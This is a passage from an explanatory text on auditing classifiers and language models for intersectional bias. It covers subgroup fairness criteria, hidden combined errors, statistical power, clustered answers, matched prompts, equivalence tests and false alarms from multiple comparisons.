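Marginal rates can even favor a group that does worse in every subgroup. *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness* (Foulds, Islam and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a fictional university. Among applicants of race 1, it admits 93% of gender A and 87% of gender B. Among applicants of race 2, it admits 73% of A and 69% of B. Gender A does better within each race, but overall the university admits 78% of A and 83% of B. This happens because 270 of the 350 applicants of gender B belong to race 1, which has the higher admission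 rates, compared with 87 of the 350 applicants of gender A.

This reversal is an instance of Simpson's paradox. An auditor who writes the prompts can prevent it by making all the subgroups the same size, but this does not prevent fairness gerrymandering.

### Formal criteria for many subgroups

Researchers have proposed several measures that cover all the subgroups at once. Kearns and colleagues compare each group's selection rate with the rate for the whole population and weight the gap by the group's size. A classifier satisfies their criterion, subgroup fairness, if for every group

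(group's share of the population) × |overall rate − group's rate| ≤ γ

where γ is a tolerance that the auditor chooses. They include the weight for a statistical reason. Estimates for very small groups are unreliable, and without some allowance for size no finite dataset could establish that a classifier treats every group fairly.

Weighting the gap by group size disadvantages minorities. Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, point out that a group whose share is smaller than the tolerance has essentially no protection. With γ at 0.01, a classifier could pass the test while rejecting every member of a group that makes up 0.9% of the population and accepting everyone else. They also show that the weight can discourage data collection. If a model is right about 85% of people overall but only 15% of a minority, the gap is 0.7. When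 the minority makes up 1% of the data, the weighted gap is 0.007. If the auditor collects more cases and the minority's share rises to 20%, the weighted gap becomes 0.14, assuming the other figures stay the same, and the same model fails at tolerances where it used to pass.

The weight makes even less sense for tests with counterfactual prompts, because the auditor decides how many prompts each group gets. Himmelreich and colleagues count 2,592 subgroups in a European example that combines ethnicity, nationality, gender and three other characteristics. With equal numbers of prompts, each subgroup would have a weight of about 0.0004, so no subgroup could fail at a tolerance of 0.01.

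Foulds and colleagues instead extend the four-fifths rule with a criterion called differential fairness, which requires the ratio between any two subgroups' rates to lie between e^(−ε) and e^ε. An ε of 0 requires identical rates, and larger values allow larger gaps. The four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8 corresponds to ε = ln(1/0.8), or about 0.22. The definition does not depend on group size.

The criterion is stricter than the four-fifths rule because it applies to every outcome, including the unfavourable one. For the lender with approval rates of 95% and 90%, the denial rates are 5% and 10%. One is twice the other, so ε is ln 2, or 0.69. In the fictional university, the lowest admission rate is 0.74 times the highest, but the highest rejection rate is about four and a half times the lowest, so ε is 1.51.

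Foulds and colleagues prove that a bound on the disparity between subgroups also holds for single characteristics. The rate for all women is a weighted average of the rates for Black women, white women and so on, so it cannot lie outside their range. If no two subgroups differ by more than a factor of 1.25, neither do women and men. A bound on single characteristics does not guarantee the same bound on subgroups, as the gerrymandered classifier shows. Testers therefore only need to check the complete combinations. Ten yes-or-no characteristics produce 1,024 of these, but 59,048 groups when partial combinations, such as all women or all disabled women, are included. Subgroup fairness has no such property, so each of those groups needs its own check.

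Differential fairness has the opposite weakness with small groups. If a model recommends none of the five people in a subgroup, the ratio is 0 and ε is infinite. Foulds and colleagues soften this by adding a small constant to the counts. Adding one to both the recommendations and the rejections turns 0 of 5 into 1 of 7, or 14%. Compared with a group at 50%, ε is still 1.25, even though a subgroup with a true rate of 50% would have all five people rejected about 3% of the time. With many small subgroups, a few such chance outcomes can determine the result.

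The simplest alternative is a worst-group gap. *Characterizing Intersectional Group Fairness with Worst-Case Comparisons* (2021) proposes dividing the lowest subgroup's value by the highest. For selection rates, this is the impact ratio of the worst-treated subgroup. Suppose a model recommends 30% of Black women and 60% of everyone else. The table compares the three measures when Black women are a small minority and when they are a quarter of the applicants.

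| Measure | Black women are 5% of applicants | Black women are 25% of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted gap for Black women (subgroup fairness) | 0.014 | 0.056 |
| ε (differential fairness) | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Lowest rate divided by highest | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Worst-group gaps and differential fairness both leave out the groups between the extremes. A model with rates of 80%, 80%, 80% and 40% has the same worst ratio as one with rates of 80%, 40%, 40% and 40%, although the second harms three groups. *Towards Intersectionality in Machine Learning* (Wang, Ramaswamy and Russakovsky, 2022) criticises pairwise comparisons for this reason and suggests also checking how the subgroups rank. In the paper's experiments with US census data, the groups with the most favourable outcomes in the data also tended to get the most favourable predictions, even from models trained under fairness constraints.

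The choice of criterion affects which groups benefit from a correction. Foulds and colleagues trained models on census data to predict whether people had high incomes. An ordinary model had an ε of 1.65. A model trained for subgroup fairness had an ε of 1.33, while one trained for differential fairness had an ε of 0.38, with accuracy of 82.3% instead of 83.5%. These values of ε come from the models' predicted probabilities. On their final yes-or-no predictions, the two corrected models had values of 1.84 and 1.68, so most of the advantage of training for differential fairness disappeared.

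None of these measures isolates an interaction. In *On the Misalignment Between Legal Notions and Statistical Metrics of Intersectional Fairness*, Kanubala and Valera simulated loan decisions in which race and gender had separate effects, only a joint effect, or both. Subgroup fairness and differential fairness responded more strongly to separate effects that added up than to a purely joint effect. They consider this a failure because they reserve the word "intersectional" for joint effects. But the measures were built to find gaps between subgroups, and a gap can matter whatever its cause. The simulation also has a scale problem, because it adds the effects before a nonlinear function converts them into probabilities, while the definition of interaction uses differences between the probabilities themselves. Effects that are purely additive before the conversion can therefore produce some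 interaction under that definition.

Himmelreich and colleagues propose testing whether a model works well enough for every group, rather than equally well. The result then depends on who bears the burden of proof. Suppose the minimum accuracy is 70% and the model is right about 16 of 20 people in a subgroup, or 80%. With so few people, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 65% to 95%. An "optimist" who presumes the model fair until the data show otherwise would pass it because 95% is above the minimum, while a "pessimist" who requires proof of fairness would fail it because 65% is below. This approach makes the uncertainty visible, but a model that is 99% accurate for white men and 71% accurate for Black women could pass both tests.

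### Errors that appear only in combination

In *HINTER*, Souani, Soremekun and colleagues (2025) tested how often language models respond to a combination of characteristics but not to either one alone. Their program, HInter, takes an existing text and replaces words that refer to race, gender or body with alternatives from a dictionary. It changes one characteristic, then the other, then both, and has a model classify each version. If the label changes only when both characteristics change, the program records a hidden intersectional error.

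In one film review, the program replaced "British" with "Pakistani" and "people" with "trans women". GPT-3.5 labelled the original review negative. It gave the same label after either replacement alone, but labelled the review positive after both.

The researchers tested 18 models on film reviews and four kinds of legal text. The program discarded about 98% of the altered texts because their grammatical structure no longer matched the original. Of the remaining texts with two changes, 14.61% received a different label from the original. Of those errors, 16.62% were hidden, meaning that an auditor who tested race, gender and body separately would have missed them.

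The share of errors that were hidden varied widely. For GPT-3.5, it was 28% on film reviews but less than 1% on European Union laws, where almost any change altered the answer. Testing combinations also does not replace testing single characteristics. Depending on the pair, 5% to 14% of the original texts that led to an error did so only when one characteristic changed alone.

A label can change because two small effects add up, so these results do not show that one in six errors involves an interaction in how the models process identity. Suppose a model calls a review positive if its internal score is above 0.50. A review starts at 0.60, and each replacement lowers the score by 0.07. After one replacement the score is 0.53 and the review is still positive, but after both it is 0.46 and the label changes. HInter would count this as a hidden error, even though the effects on the score are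 purely additive. Whether the effects add or interact matters to a developer trying to find the cause, though it may not matter to a person who loses a loan because of the combination.

HInter also does not measure disadvantage. It counts any change of label, including the change to positive for the review about Pakistani moviegoers and trans women. Some replacements alter more than identity, as when the program changed "funny and cute" to "funny and manly" in a description of a cartoon. Two replacements also alter a text more than one does, so some hidden errors may result from the amount of editing rather than from intersectional bias. Comparing them with pairs of neutral replacements would help to separate the two. The models are several generations old, and they chose from fixed labels instead of writing free text.

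### How far to divide

The trial judge in *DeGraffenreid* worried about endless combinations of protected classes, and philosophers have developed the same objection. Kong presents it as a dilemma. An auditor who wants equal rates for every possible subgroup must move from Black women to working-class Black women, then to disabled working-class Black women, and so on until every group contains one person. An auditor who stops earlier has to choose the groups arbitrarily, which again allows gerrymandering among the groups left out.

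Kearns and colleagues accept that nobody can demand equal treatment for every possible subgroup. Any imperfect classifier is "unfair" to the set of people it got wrong, but that group is defined only after seeing the results. They therefore limit the test to groups defined by simple rules, such as combinations of listed characteristics, and show that a large enough dataset can then give reliable estimates. This excludes absurd groups but does not determine which characteristics to list.

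Sample size also limits how finely an auditor can usefully divide groups. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, calculates the smallest disparity an auditor could detect in a subgroup of a given size. Once subgroups are too small for disparities to be detected, an auditor has reason to stop dividing them, but can't conclude that smaller groups are treated fairly. This limit is weaker for language models because an auditor can generate more text about any group.

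The better reply is that the choice of groups need not be arbitrary. Wang and colleagues recommend combining knowledge of the subject with empirical checks to choose groups for training a model, then evaluating the model on as many known groups as possible. Himmelreich and colleagues mention that Hungarian Roma face discrimination in housing and French people of North African descent in employment. An auditor of a Hungarian rental tool thus has a reason to examine Roma applicants but no comparable reason to examine left-handed ones. An auditor can also search the data for badly served groups that nobody had thought of, as Debelak (2026) does in *FairTree*, although searching many subgroups produces false alarms. Gasdaglis and Madva, in *Intersectionality as a Regulative Ideal*, concede that the regress is a problem for intersectionality as a theory of any one subject. They would treat intersectionality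 as a guide to inquiry, so that an auditor keeps looking for overlooked groups without expecting a final list.

Another objection is that dividing people into cells treats identity as a sum of labels. According to Kong, intersectionality is mainly about systems of oppression, such as racism and sexism, and the categories matter because of those systems. Splitting the results by race and sex can show that face recognition fails on Black women, but not why the training images included so few of them or why the companies failed to notice. *Factoring the Matrix of Domination* (2023), a critical review of research on fairness in AI, found that papers often discuss subgroups without their social or historical context.

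The criticism is partly wrong about the arithmetic. Calculating a separate rate for Black women does not assume that their treatment is the sum of the effects of race and gender. Only an interaction test adds those effects together, and it does so to check whether the sum is an accurate prediction.

The point about context is harder to answer with a measure. The gerrymandered classifier rejects all Black women and all white men, and every criterion above treats the two groups identically. Someone who thinks a history of exclusion makes one rejection worse has to bring that judgement from outside the data. However, Kong does not propose giving up the categories, and an auditor who gave them up could not detect either group's exclusion.

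## Sample size and statistical power

Dividing applicants into finer groups leaves fewer people in each, and a test on few people misses most disparities. The small employer in the earlier example selected 12 of 20 men and 9 of 20 women. If its true selection rates were 60% and 45%, the z-test would find a significant gap in only about one sample in six. This figure is the test's statistical power, its chance of detecting a real disparity of a given size. Auditors usually aim for at least 80%.

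Low power also distorts the gaps that auditors find. At this employer, only a gap of about 31 points or more would be significant, so any significant gap against women would be at least twice the true gap of 15 points.

### How many cases a comparison needs

Suppose two groups of n people have true selection rates p₁ and p₂, which differ by d. The standard error of the observed gap is

SE = √( [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n )

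The gap is significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. In repeated samples, the observed gaps form a bell curve around the true gap, and 80% of a bell curve lies above the point 0.84 standard errors below its centre. For 80% power, the true gap must therefore be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors. Setting d equal to 2.8 × SE and solving for n gives

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / d²

For rates of 50% and 40%, the bracket is 0.25 + 0.24 = 0.49 and d² is 0.01, so n is 385. A slightly more exact version uses the pooled rate, as the z-test does, and gives 388, so an auditor needs about 390 people in each group.

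For rates of 1% and 2%, such as the rates of harmful text in the earlier example, the bracket is only 0.0295, but d² is 0.0001, so n rises to about 2,300. The comparison needs six times as many cases, even though one group's rate is double the other's, because the gap is only one percentage point. With 2,300 texts about each group, the auditor can expect only 23 harmful texts about one group and 46 about the other.

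The same formula gives the minimum detectable disparity, the smallest gap that a test would find with 80% power:

minimum detectable disparity = 2.8 × √( 2p(1 − p) / n )

When the rates being compared are near 50%, the smallest gap an audit can reliably detect is about 20 percentage points with 100 people in each group, 6.3 points with 1,000 and 2 points with 10,000. Halving the detectable gap takes four times as much data. The smallest group limits what an audit can detect, which is why *KAISEN* (2026), a method for auditing medical risk models, calculates the detectable gap from the smallest cell. An audit with 100 Black women could reliably detect only gaps of 14 points or more, even with an unlimited number of white men.

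For scores such as the length or warmth of a letter, the sample size needed in each group is 15.7 divided by the square of the standardised mean difference. *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026), a study of gender bias in essays that students wrote with a language model's help, had about 20 essays per gender in each condition. That was enough to detect only very large differences, of about 0.9 standard deviations or more. With a neutral model, the difference was 0.22 and not significant. The paper attributes this to insufficient power "rather than absent bias", but the result is consistent with either explanation. Detecting a difference of 0.22 would take about 320 essays per gender.

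### Why interactions need more data

An interaction is the difference between two gaps, each with its own sampling error. Suppose N applicants are divided equally among white men, white women, Black men and Black women, and let v = p(1 − p), assumed to be about the same in every group.

To estimate the gap between women and men, the auditor compares two groups of N/2 people. The variance of that gap (the square of its standard error) is 2v/N + 2v/N = 4v/N. To estimate the interaction, the auditor adds and subtracts four separate rates, each based on N/4 people and each with a variance of 4v/N. These variances sum to 16v/N, which is four times the variance of the gap, so the standard error is twice as large.

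Detecting an interaction as large as the overall gap takes four times as many applicants as detecting the gap itself. Interactions are often smaller, and one half the size of the gap takes 16 times as many. For example, detecting a 10-point gap between women and men takes about 780 applicants in total, while detecting a 5-point interaction takes about 12,500, or about 3,100 in each of the four cells.

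Large interactions are easier to detect. The hospital in the earlier example interviewed Black women at a rate 15 percentage points below the additive prediction, and about 310 applicants per cell would be enough to detect that. But an audit designed to find ordinary race and sex gaps will usually miss a modest interaction, so not finding one is weak evidence that the disadvantages don't compound.

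### Small subgroups

The z-test has little statistical power in small groups, and it is also unreliable there because the bell curve approximates small counts poorly. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against methods that rely on this approximation when there are fewer than a few hundred data points.

An exact test calculates the probability of each possible result directly. If everyone has a 50% chance of selection, a group of five will all be rejected 3.1% of the time and all be selected 3.1% of the time. Together these come to 6.3%, so even the most extreme result is not statistically significant at the 5% level. Fisher's exact test does this kind of calculation for two samples. It prevents false alarms from small counts, but it cannot make up for the lack of data in a group of five.

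*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) uses different tests for large and small subgroups. The procedure counts the favourable and unfavourable outcomes in the subgroup and among everyone else. If all four counts are at least 30, it applies a Wald test, a close relative of the z-test. Otherwise it uses a Bayesian calculation, which starts by assuming that all selection rates are equally plausible and updates that assumption with the observed counts. The result is a range that contains the true gap in selection rates with 95% probability, and the subgroup fails if that range excludes zero.

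An example from US census data shows why the researchers switch to a Bayesian method. They trained a model to predict who earns more than $50,000, and one test set contained only two girls under 18 whose race was recorded as "Other". The Wald method put the gap between their rate of favourable predictions and everyone else's at 19.2 to 20.4 percentage points, a range far too narrow for a sample of two. The method estimates a group's uncertainty from p(1 − p), where p is its rate of favourable predictions, and this was zero because both girls got the same prediction. Bootstrapping, which redraws samples from the observed data, gave the same range because every redraw from two identical outcomes is the same. The Bayesian range ran from 19 points below everyone else's rate to 49 points above it.

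The cutoff does not have to be exactly 30. Over all subgroups and 20 random splits of the census data, the procedure flagged about 1,097 violations with any cutoff from 20 upwards, but 1,159 when it almost always used the Wald test. The extra 62 are probably mostly false alarms.

Ferrara and colleagues also calculate when a subgroup is too small for the test to detect discrimination. If a model rejects 90% of people overall, a subgroup needs at least 35 members before the test can find it disadvantaged, even if all of them are rejected. In a smaller subgroup, everyone could too easily be rejected by chance.

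*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) used simulated data with a known disparity to measure how quickly power grows with subgroup size. The simulated model correctly accepted 85% of the deserving cases in a very large reference group but only 70% in small subgroups, a gap of 0.15. The test found the gap significant in about 9% of subgroups with 5 deserving cases, 52% with 30, 85% with 80 and 95% with 120. The 9% rate is barely above the test's expected false positive rate of 5% when no gap exists.

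The paper therefore recommends treating an uncertified subgroup as unresolved. On a German dataset of 1,000 loan applicants, its audit certified an average of 0.3 violations among about 31 subgroups. This low number may only mean that the subgroups were too small. The paper suggests that an auditor who suspects harm in such a subgroup look for other evidence, such as how the decision procedure works, which information it uses and how the organisation has behaved in the past.

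### Partial pooling

Another response to small cells is partial pooling, which estimates the subgroups together and draws noisy estimates towards the values that the other groups predict. In a simple version, the estimate for a subgroup is

w × observed rate + (1 − w) × predicted rate, where w = t² / (t² + s²)

Here s is the standard error of the subgroup's observed rate, and t is the typical difference between a subgroup's true rate and its predicted rate. Large subgroups have a small s, so their estimates stay close to their observed rates.

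Suppose only 20 Black women applied to the hospital and it interviewed 4 of them, or 20%, while the additive prediction was 35%. The standard error is about 10.7 points. If true rates typically lie within about 5 points of the prediction, the observed rate gets a weight w of 0.18, and the pooled estimate is 32%. With 500 Black women and the same observed rate, w would be 0.85 and the pooled estimate would be 22%.

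Pooling has corrected a misleading figure if the 4 interviews out of 20 were bad luck, but it has hidden most of the disparity if the hospital really interviews Black women at a rate of 20%. This risk is especially serious in an intersectional audit because the method shrinks the interaction that the audit is meant to detect.

The result also depends on t. An auditor with dozens of subgroups can estimate t from the data, but an auditor with only four cells has to assume a value, because four cells contain only one interaction. Partial pooling works best for ranking many small subgroups or deciding where to collect more data. Auditors who use it should also publish the raw rates and counts, so that readers can see which estimates rely mostly on data from other groups.

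### Repeated answers are not independent

An auditor cannot escape all these limits by asking a language model for more answers to the same prompt, because those answers resemble one another. The model recommends a strong résumé in most runs and a weak one in few, so the hundredth answer about one résumé adds little to what the first 99 showed about how the model treats résumés in general.

Survey statisticians measure this with the design effect, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* (2026) applies to language models. It is the factor by which clustering increases the variance:

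design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of answers per prompt and ρ is the intra-prompt correlation, the share of the total variation that lies between prompts. With 50 prompts, 100 answers to each and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.3 = 30.7. The 5,000 answers are worth 5,000/30.7, or about 160 independent ones. An auditor who treated them all as independent would underestimate the standard error by a factor of 5.5.

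| Prompts | Answers to each | Total answers | Equivalent independent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 | 5,000 | 163 |
| 50 | 1,000 | 50,000 | 166 |
| 500 | 10 | 5,000 | 1,351 |
| 5,000 | 1 | 5,000 | 5,000 |

With 50 prompts, the equivalent number can never exceed 50/0.3, or 167, so money is better spent on new prompts than on repeats.

Correlations this high occur in practice. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individual people, found a correlation of 0.258 with 20 answers per prompt, so 2,400 answers gave as much information as 407 independent ones. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), models rated the same items repeatedly. The correlation on one benchmark ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten ratings gave as much information as between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones.

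*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which grow when answers to related questions deviate from the average in the same direction. They need a reasonable number of clusters. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) warns that clustered standard errors are too small when a benchmark draws on only a few sources, and that a sample with one source per category cannot show how much sources differ.

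A simpler approach is to average the answers within each cluster and test the averages. *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) did this with about 2 billion data points. It calculated one average score for each entity mentioned in the prompts, so the sample size in its tests was the number of entities, not the number of answers.

### Matched prompts and sampled names

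Matched prompts reduce the problem considerably. If the auditor submits the same 50 résumés under both names, differences in résumé quality affect both groups' rates in the same way and cancel when one rate is subtracted from the other. The randomness of individual answers and any variation in the name's effect from one résumé to another still add error.

The table gives the minimum detectable disparity for 50 résumés per name with a correlation of 0.3 and a recommendation rate near 50%.

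| Design | Answers per résumé and name | Minimum detectable disparity |
|---|---|---|
| Different résumés for each name | 100 | 15.5 points |
| Same résumés, name has the same effect on all | 100 | 2.3 points |
| Same résumés, name's effect varies by 5 points | 100 | 3.1 points |
| Same résumés, name's effect varies by 5 points | Unlimited | 2.0 points |

"Varies by 5 points" means the effect has a standard deviation of 5 points across résumés. Extra answers help more than in the unmatched design, but the benefit levels off.

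The analysis has to use the matching too. Suppose a model judges 1,000 résumés once under each name. It recommends 600 under both names, rejects 320 under both, and recommends 50 only under the first name and 30 only under the second. The ordinary z-test compares the recommendation rates, 65% and 63%, and gives a z of 0.9. McNemar's test uses only the 80 résumés where the decision changed and gives a z of (50 − 30)/√80, or 2.2, which is significant. With paired tests, *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) detected shifts of 3 to 5 percentage points in models' hiring decisions.

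Matching does not always eliminate clustering. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared models, rather than groups, on the same test questions and measured how strongly the paired differences correlated within a subject. The median correlation was 0.001, which nearly doubles the variance when each subject has about 859 questions. The highest correlation, 0.036, multiplies the variance by about 32.

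A matched design can also lose its matching when an auditor analyses only part of it. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested whether rewording a prompt changed how five models rated job applicants with different names. Rewording at first seemed to shift the gap in ratings between Black and white names by 0.32 points on a five-point scale, but in that part of the experiment the two groups of names had appeared on different applications. When the comparison used the same applications, the shift fell to 0.01 points.

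The names are also a sample. If an auditor uses only one name for each group, they cannot separate the effect of the group from the effect of that name, however many résumés they test. If they use five names per group, and recommendation rates for names within a group have a standard deviation of 2 points, the minimum detectable disparity is at least 3.5 points, even with unlimited résumés and answers. The same applies to job descriptions and instructions if the auditor wants to generalise beyond the ones tested.

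Vohra and Ravikiran used five names for each of eight combinations of race and gender, on 12 applications in each of three fields. They estimated separate effects for names and applications, then repeated the analysis leaving out one name or application at a time. They still describe 12 applications per field as a narrow basis for general claims.

### Significant but trivial gaps

Almost any change to a prompt has some effect on a model's output, so an audit with enough prompts and names will nearly always find a statistically significant gap. That gap may still be trivial, as it was for the employer with 10,000 applicants of each sex.

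An equivalence test checks whether the gap is small enough to ignore. The auditor first chooses a margin, say 3 points. The usual method, two one-sided tests, separately checks whether the data rule out a gap of 3 points or more in each direction. In practice, the model passes if the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies entirely between −3 and +3.

| Observed gap | 90% interval | Significantly different from zero? | Smaller than 3 points? |
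|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 0.8 to 1.2 | Yes | Yes |
| 1 point | −5 to 7 | No | Unresolved |
| 6 points | 5 to 7 | Yes | No |

A conventional test would flag the model in the first row and clear the one in the second, although the first is known to have a small gap and the second may have a large one. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) favours equivalence tests for regulatory audits because they put the burden of proof on the company. A company cannot pass by collecting too little data, and one with a fair model is more likely to pass if it collects more. Showing that a gap is below 3 points takes about 4,800 independent answers per group if the true gap is zero and rates are near 50%.

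In real audits, a gap can be statistically significant and still pass an equivalence test. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) reports a gap of 3.2 points and an impact ratio of 0.97 in one comparison of two groups by a language model. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about four times in a billion, but the gap also passed the equivalence test.

The margin, meaning the largest gap between groups that the audit will accept, is hard to choose. The four-fifths rule does not supply a constant margin, because the gap it allows in percentage points depends on the comparison group's selection rate. An auditor who picks the margin after seeing the results can make almost any model pass, so it has to be set in advance and justified by the consequences for the people affected.

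Vohra and Ravikiran took their margins from an earlier study of the same question. That study reported that models comparing applicants side by side ranked some minority applicants lower, by up to 0.067 rank positions. The new audit found no significant gap in hiring, but its 95% interval ran from −0.15 to 0.20 positions, too wide to rule out the earlier result. After collecting 12,000 more ranked places, the researchers could exclude any hiring gap above 0.052 positions. For lending and medical triage, they could exclude only gaps above 0.132 and 0.232 positions, respectively, so a gap as large as the one in the earlier study remains possible in both.

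They also planted disparities in the triage rankings to see whether the audit would find them. It measured a planted gap of 0.50 positions as 0.48 and one of 0.10 as 0.08, but the interval for the smaller gap included zero, so the audit could not reliably detect gaps as small as the one in dispute. In a similar check, *Biases in the Blind Spot* gave a model hidden instructions to favour or penalise certain applicants and detected 85% of these biases.

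These intervals do not cover every source of variation. Some of the services Vohra and Ravikiran used returned varying answers even at temperature 0, and the equivalence bounds do not include this variation. *Same Model, Different People* ran one model under different numerical settings, such as lower-precision arithmetic, and the impact ratio for one pair of groups ranged from 0.66 to 0.73.

### Absolute differences need a baseline

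Auditors of free text often measure the absolute difference between two answers, for instance in length. This difference is never negative, so random variation pushes its average above zero. If a model writes letters whose lengths have a standard deviation of 30 words, two letters about the same person will differ by 34 words on average. An average difference of 34 words between letters about a Black woman and letters about a white man would therefore be no evidence of bias.

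Differences between groups should be compared with differences between reruns for the same group. The auditor generates pairs of answers both within and across groups, then subtracts the average within-group difference from the average between-group difference. If letters differ by an average of 38 words across groups and 34 within them, the excess is 4 words. *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity* (2026) applies this approach to models that respond to speech, subtracting the difference between responses to repeated renderings of the same input from the difference between responses to two voices.

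Repeating an identical prompt measures only how much the model's output varies by chance. At temperature 0 that variation may be very small, but changing Emily to Anne, a name from the same group, could still alter an early word and everything after it. An audit that uses names to signal group membership therefore has a better baseline if it also compares outputs for different names from the same group.

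*Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (Veldanda, 2026) does not report such a baseline. Veldanda gave five models 80 scenarios in hiring, medicine, credit and law. Each scenario stated a decision, which the model had to explain for each of two people who differed only in a demographic cue, usually a name. Veldanda compared the 400 pairs of explanations on eight measures, including length, sentiment and hedging, and found significant disparities on all eight, with p-values below 10⁻⁶².

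Those p-values come from Wilcoxon signed-rank tests of whether the absolute differences are above zero. For any 400 positive numbers, however small, this test returns its minimum p-value, about 10⁻⁶⁷. Four of the eight measures have the same corrected p-value, 2.7 × 10⁻⁶⁷, which suggests that they reached this minimum. The results show that changing the cue changed the text, but not that the change depended on the group.

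The lack of a baseline also makes it harder to compare models. Explanations from Qwen3 32B differed in length by 74 words on average, and those from LLaMA 3.3 70B by 12.6. Qwen3 may treat groups less equally, or its wording may be more sensitive to any change in the prompt.

Veldanda also reports signed differences, which do not have this problem because random variation in opposite directions cancels out. Only 4 of these 25 comparisons were significant, without correction for the number of tests. Explanations for women were 17 words longer than those for men and gave more reasons. Explanations for Muslims gave fewer reasons than those for Christians and used harder language. This is much weaker evidence of systematic disparities than the headline result, though we would expect only about one significant result in 25 by chance.

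Veldanda's study had 35 pairs for intersecting groups, from seven scenarios and five models. It found no sign that disparities were larger for these groups than for single characteristics. Even if all the pairs were independent, a sample of that size could reliably detect only differences of about half a standard deviation or more. Veldanda acknowledges the low power but still calls the null result informative. An equivalence test would have shown how large a compounding effect the data could exclude.

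### Auditing with fewer queries

Outside auditors may have to pay for each query or work within a limit, so some researchers try to choose the most informative queries. In *Audit Me If You Can*, Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026) train two smaller models to imitate the answers the audited model has given so far. One has the largest gap between groups that is consistent with those answers, and the other has the smallest. The auditor then queries the audited model on the cases where the two disagree most, retrains both, and repeats until their gaps are close enough.

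Hartmann and colleagues tested the method on a hate-speech detector that they had deliberately biased. They measured how much better the detector separated toxic from harmless comments for one group than for another, on a scale where 1 is perfect separation. Estimating this gap to within 0.02 took 144 queries with the method, compared with 5,956 with random sampling balanced across groups. The reduction in queries was smaller when they accepted a larger error. Estimating the gap to within 0.05 for a commercial model that inferred occupations from biographies took 148 queries with the method and 212 with balanced sampling.

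The method requires a numerical score for each case and a known correct answer, such as whether a comment is toxic. A reference letter has neither, so an auditor would first have to turn the letters into scores and decide what a correct score is.

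## Testing many subgroups at once

An audit of intersecting groups usually involves multiple tests. New York's seven categories of race and ethnicity, crossed with two sexes, make 14 cells. Comparing every pair of cells takes 14 × 13 / 2 = 91 comparisons, and repeating them for five models, four tasks and three outcomes brings the total to 5,460. At the 5% significance level, about 273 of these would look like discrimination even if every model treated everyone alike.

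### How false alarms add up

Suppose a model treats all 14 cells alike, and an auditor tests each cell once against a fixed benchmark. Each test has a 95% chance of correctly finding nothing. If the tests are independent, the chance that all 14 find nothing is 0.95¹⁴, or 49%, which leaves a 51% chance of at least one false alarm. Statisticians call this chance the family-wise error rate. For m independent tests at significance level α,

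family-wise error rate = 1 − (1 − α)^m

The 91 pairwise comparisons are not independent, because each cell appears in 13 of them. For large cells of equal size, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 79%, rather than the 99% given by the formula for independent tests. The overlap also makes false alarms arrive in clusters. If Black women have an unusually low rate in one sample by chance, several of their 13 comparisons may be significant at once and look like separate findings, even though they all result from that one low rate.

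### Dividing by the most favoured group

A single impact ratio can hide many comparisons. Its denominator is the highest of 14 observed rates, and chance usually raises the highest rate somewhat and lowers the lowest.

Suppose each of 14 groups has 50 members and a true selection rate of 50%. The standard error of each observed rate is 7.1 points. The highest of 14 draws from a bell curve is on average 1.7 standard errors above the centre, so the highest observed rate averages about 62% and the lowest about 38%. The ratio of the lowest to the highest is about 0.61, even though there is no bias. In a typical sample, about six of the 14 groups would fail the four-fifths rule.

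| Groups | Members in each | Average highest rate | Average lowest rate | Lowest divided by highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 54% | 46% | 0.85 |
| 14 | 50 | 62% | 38% | 0.61 |
| 14 | 500 | 54% | 46% | 0.86 |
| 14 | 5,000 | 51% | 49% | 0.95 |

Each of the 14 groups would need about 235 members to bring the last figure up to 0.8.

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, found this upward bias in all six summary measures of disparity they examined, including the gap and the ratio between the highest and lowest groups. When they divided 5,000 simulated people into 5 to 150 equal groups, the upward bias grew with the number of groups. An auditor could therefore conclude that a model discriminates more by language than by age only because the data contain 40 languages and 15 age bands.

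Their correction uses the variance, which measures how widely the groups' rates spread around their average. Sampling error inflates the observed variance by an amount that an auditor can estimate, so they subtract it:

corrected variance = observed variance of the group rates − average squared standard error

With 14 groups of 50, the observed variance and the squared standard error both average 0.005, so subtracting the second from the first leaves an average of zero. Bootstrapped intervals need a second correction because resampling the data adds more sampling error. In simulations with 100 equally treated groups, none of the 95% intervals contained the true variance of zero without this second correction, while more than 99% did with it.

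The correction changed the conclusion on real data. Lum and colleagues trained a model on US census records to predict high incomes and measured how many of the actual high earners in each group it identified. The uncorrected intervals showed clear differences by race and by age, but the corrected ones included zero. This does not show that the model treated everyone alike, since the smallest of the eight age bands had only about 15 people (0.1% of the test data).

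Dropping small groups also reduces the noise, but Lum and colleagues object that it excludes people who are often already marginalised. The corrected variance includes them, but it measures only the overall spread, not which groups are worse off. An auditor who needs a ratio can fix the comparison group in advance, as fair-lending analysts do. The denominator then no longer depends on the results, but the lowest group is still picked from many after the results are known, so its score may be low partly by chance.

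### Correcting a list of p-values

Most corrections start from p-values. A p-value is the chance that luck alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one. Suppose an auditor tests 14 cells and sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. The table gives the first seven, and the rest are above 0.1. Without a correction, the auditor would report gaps in the six cells with p-values below 0.05.

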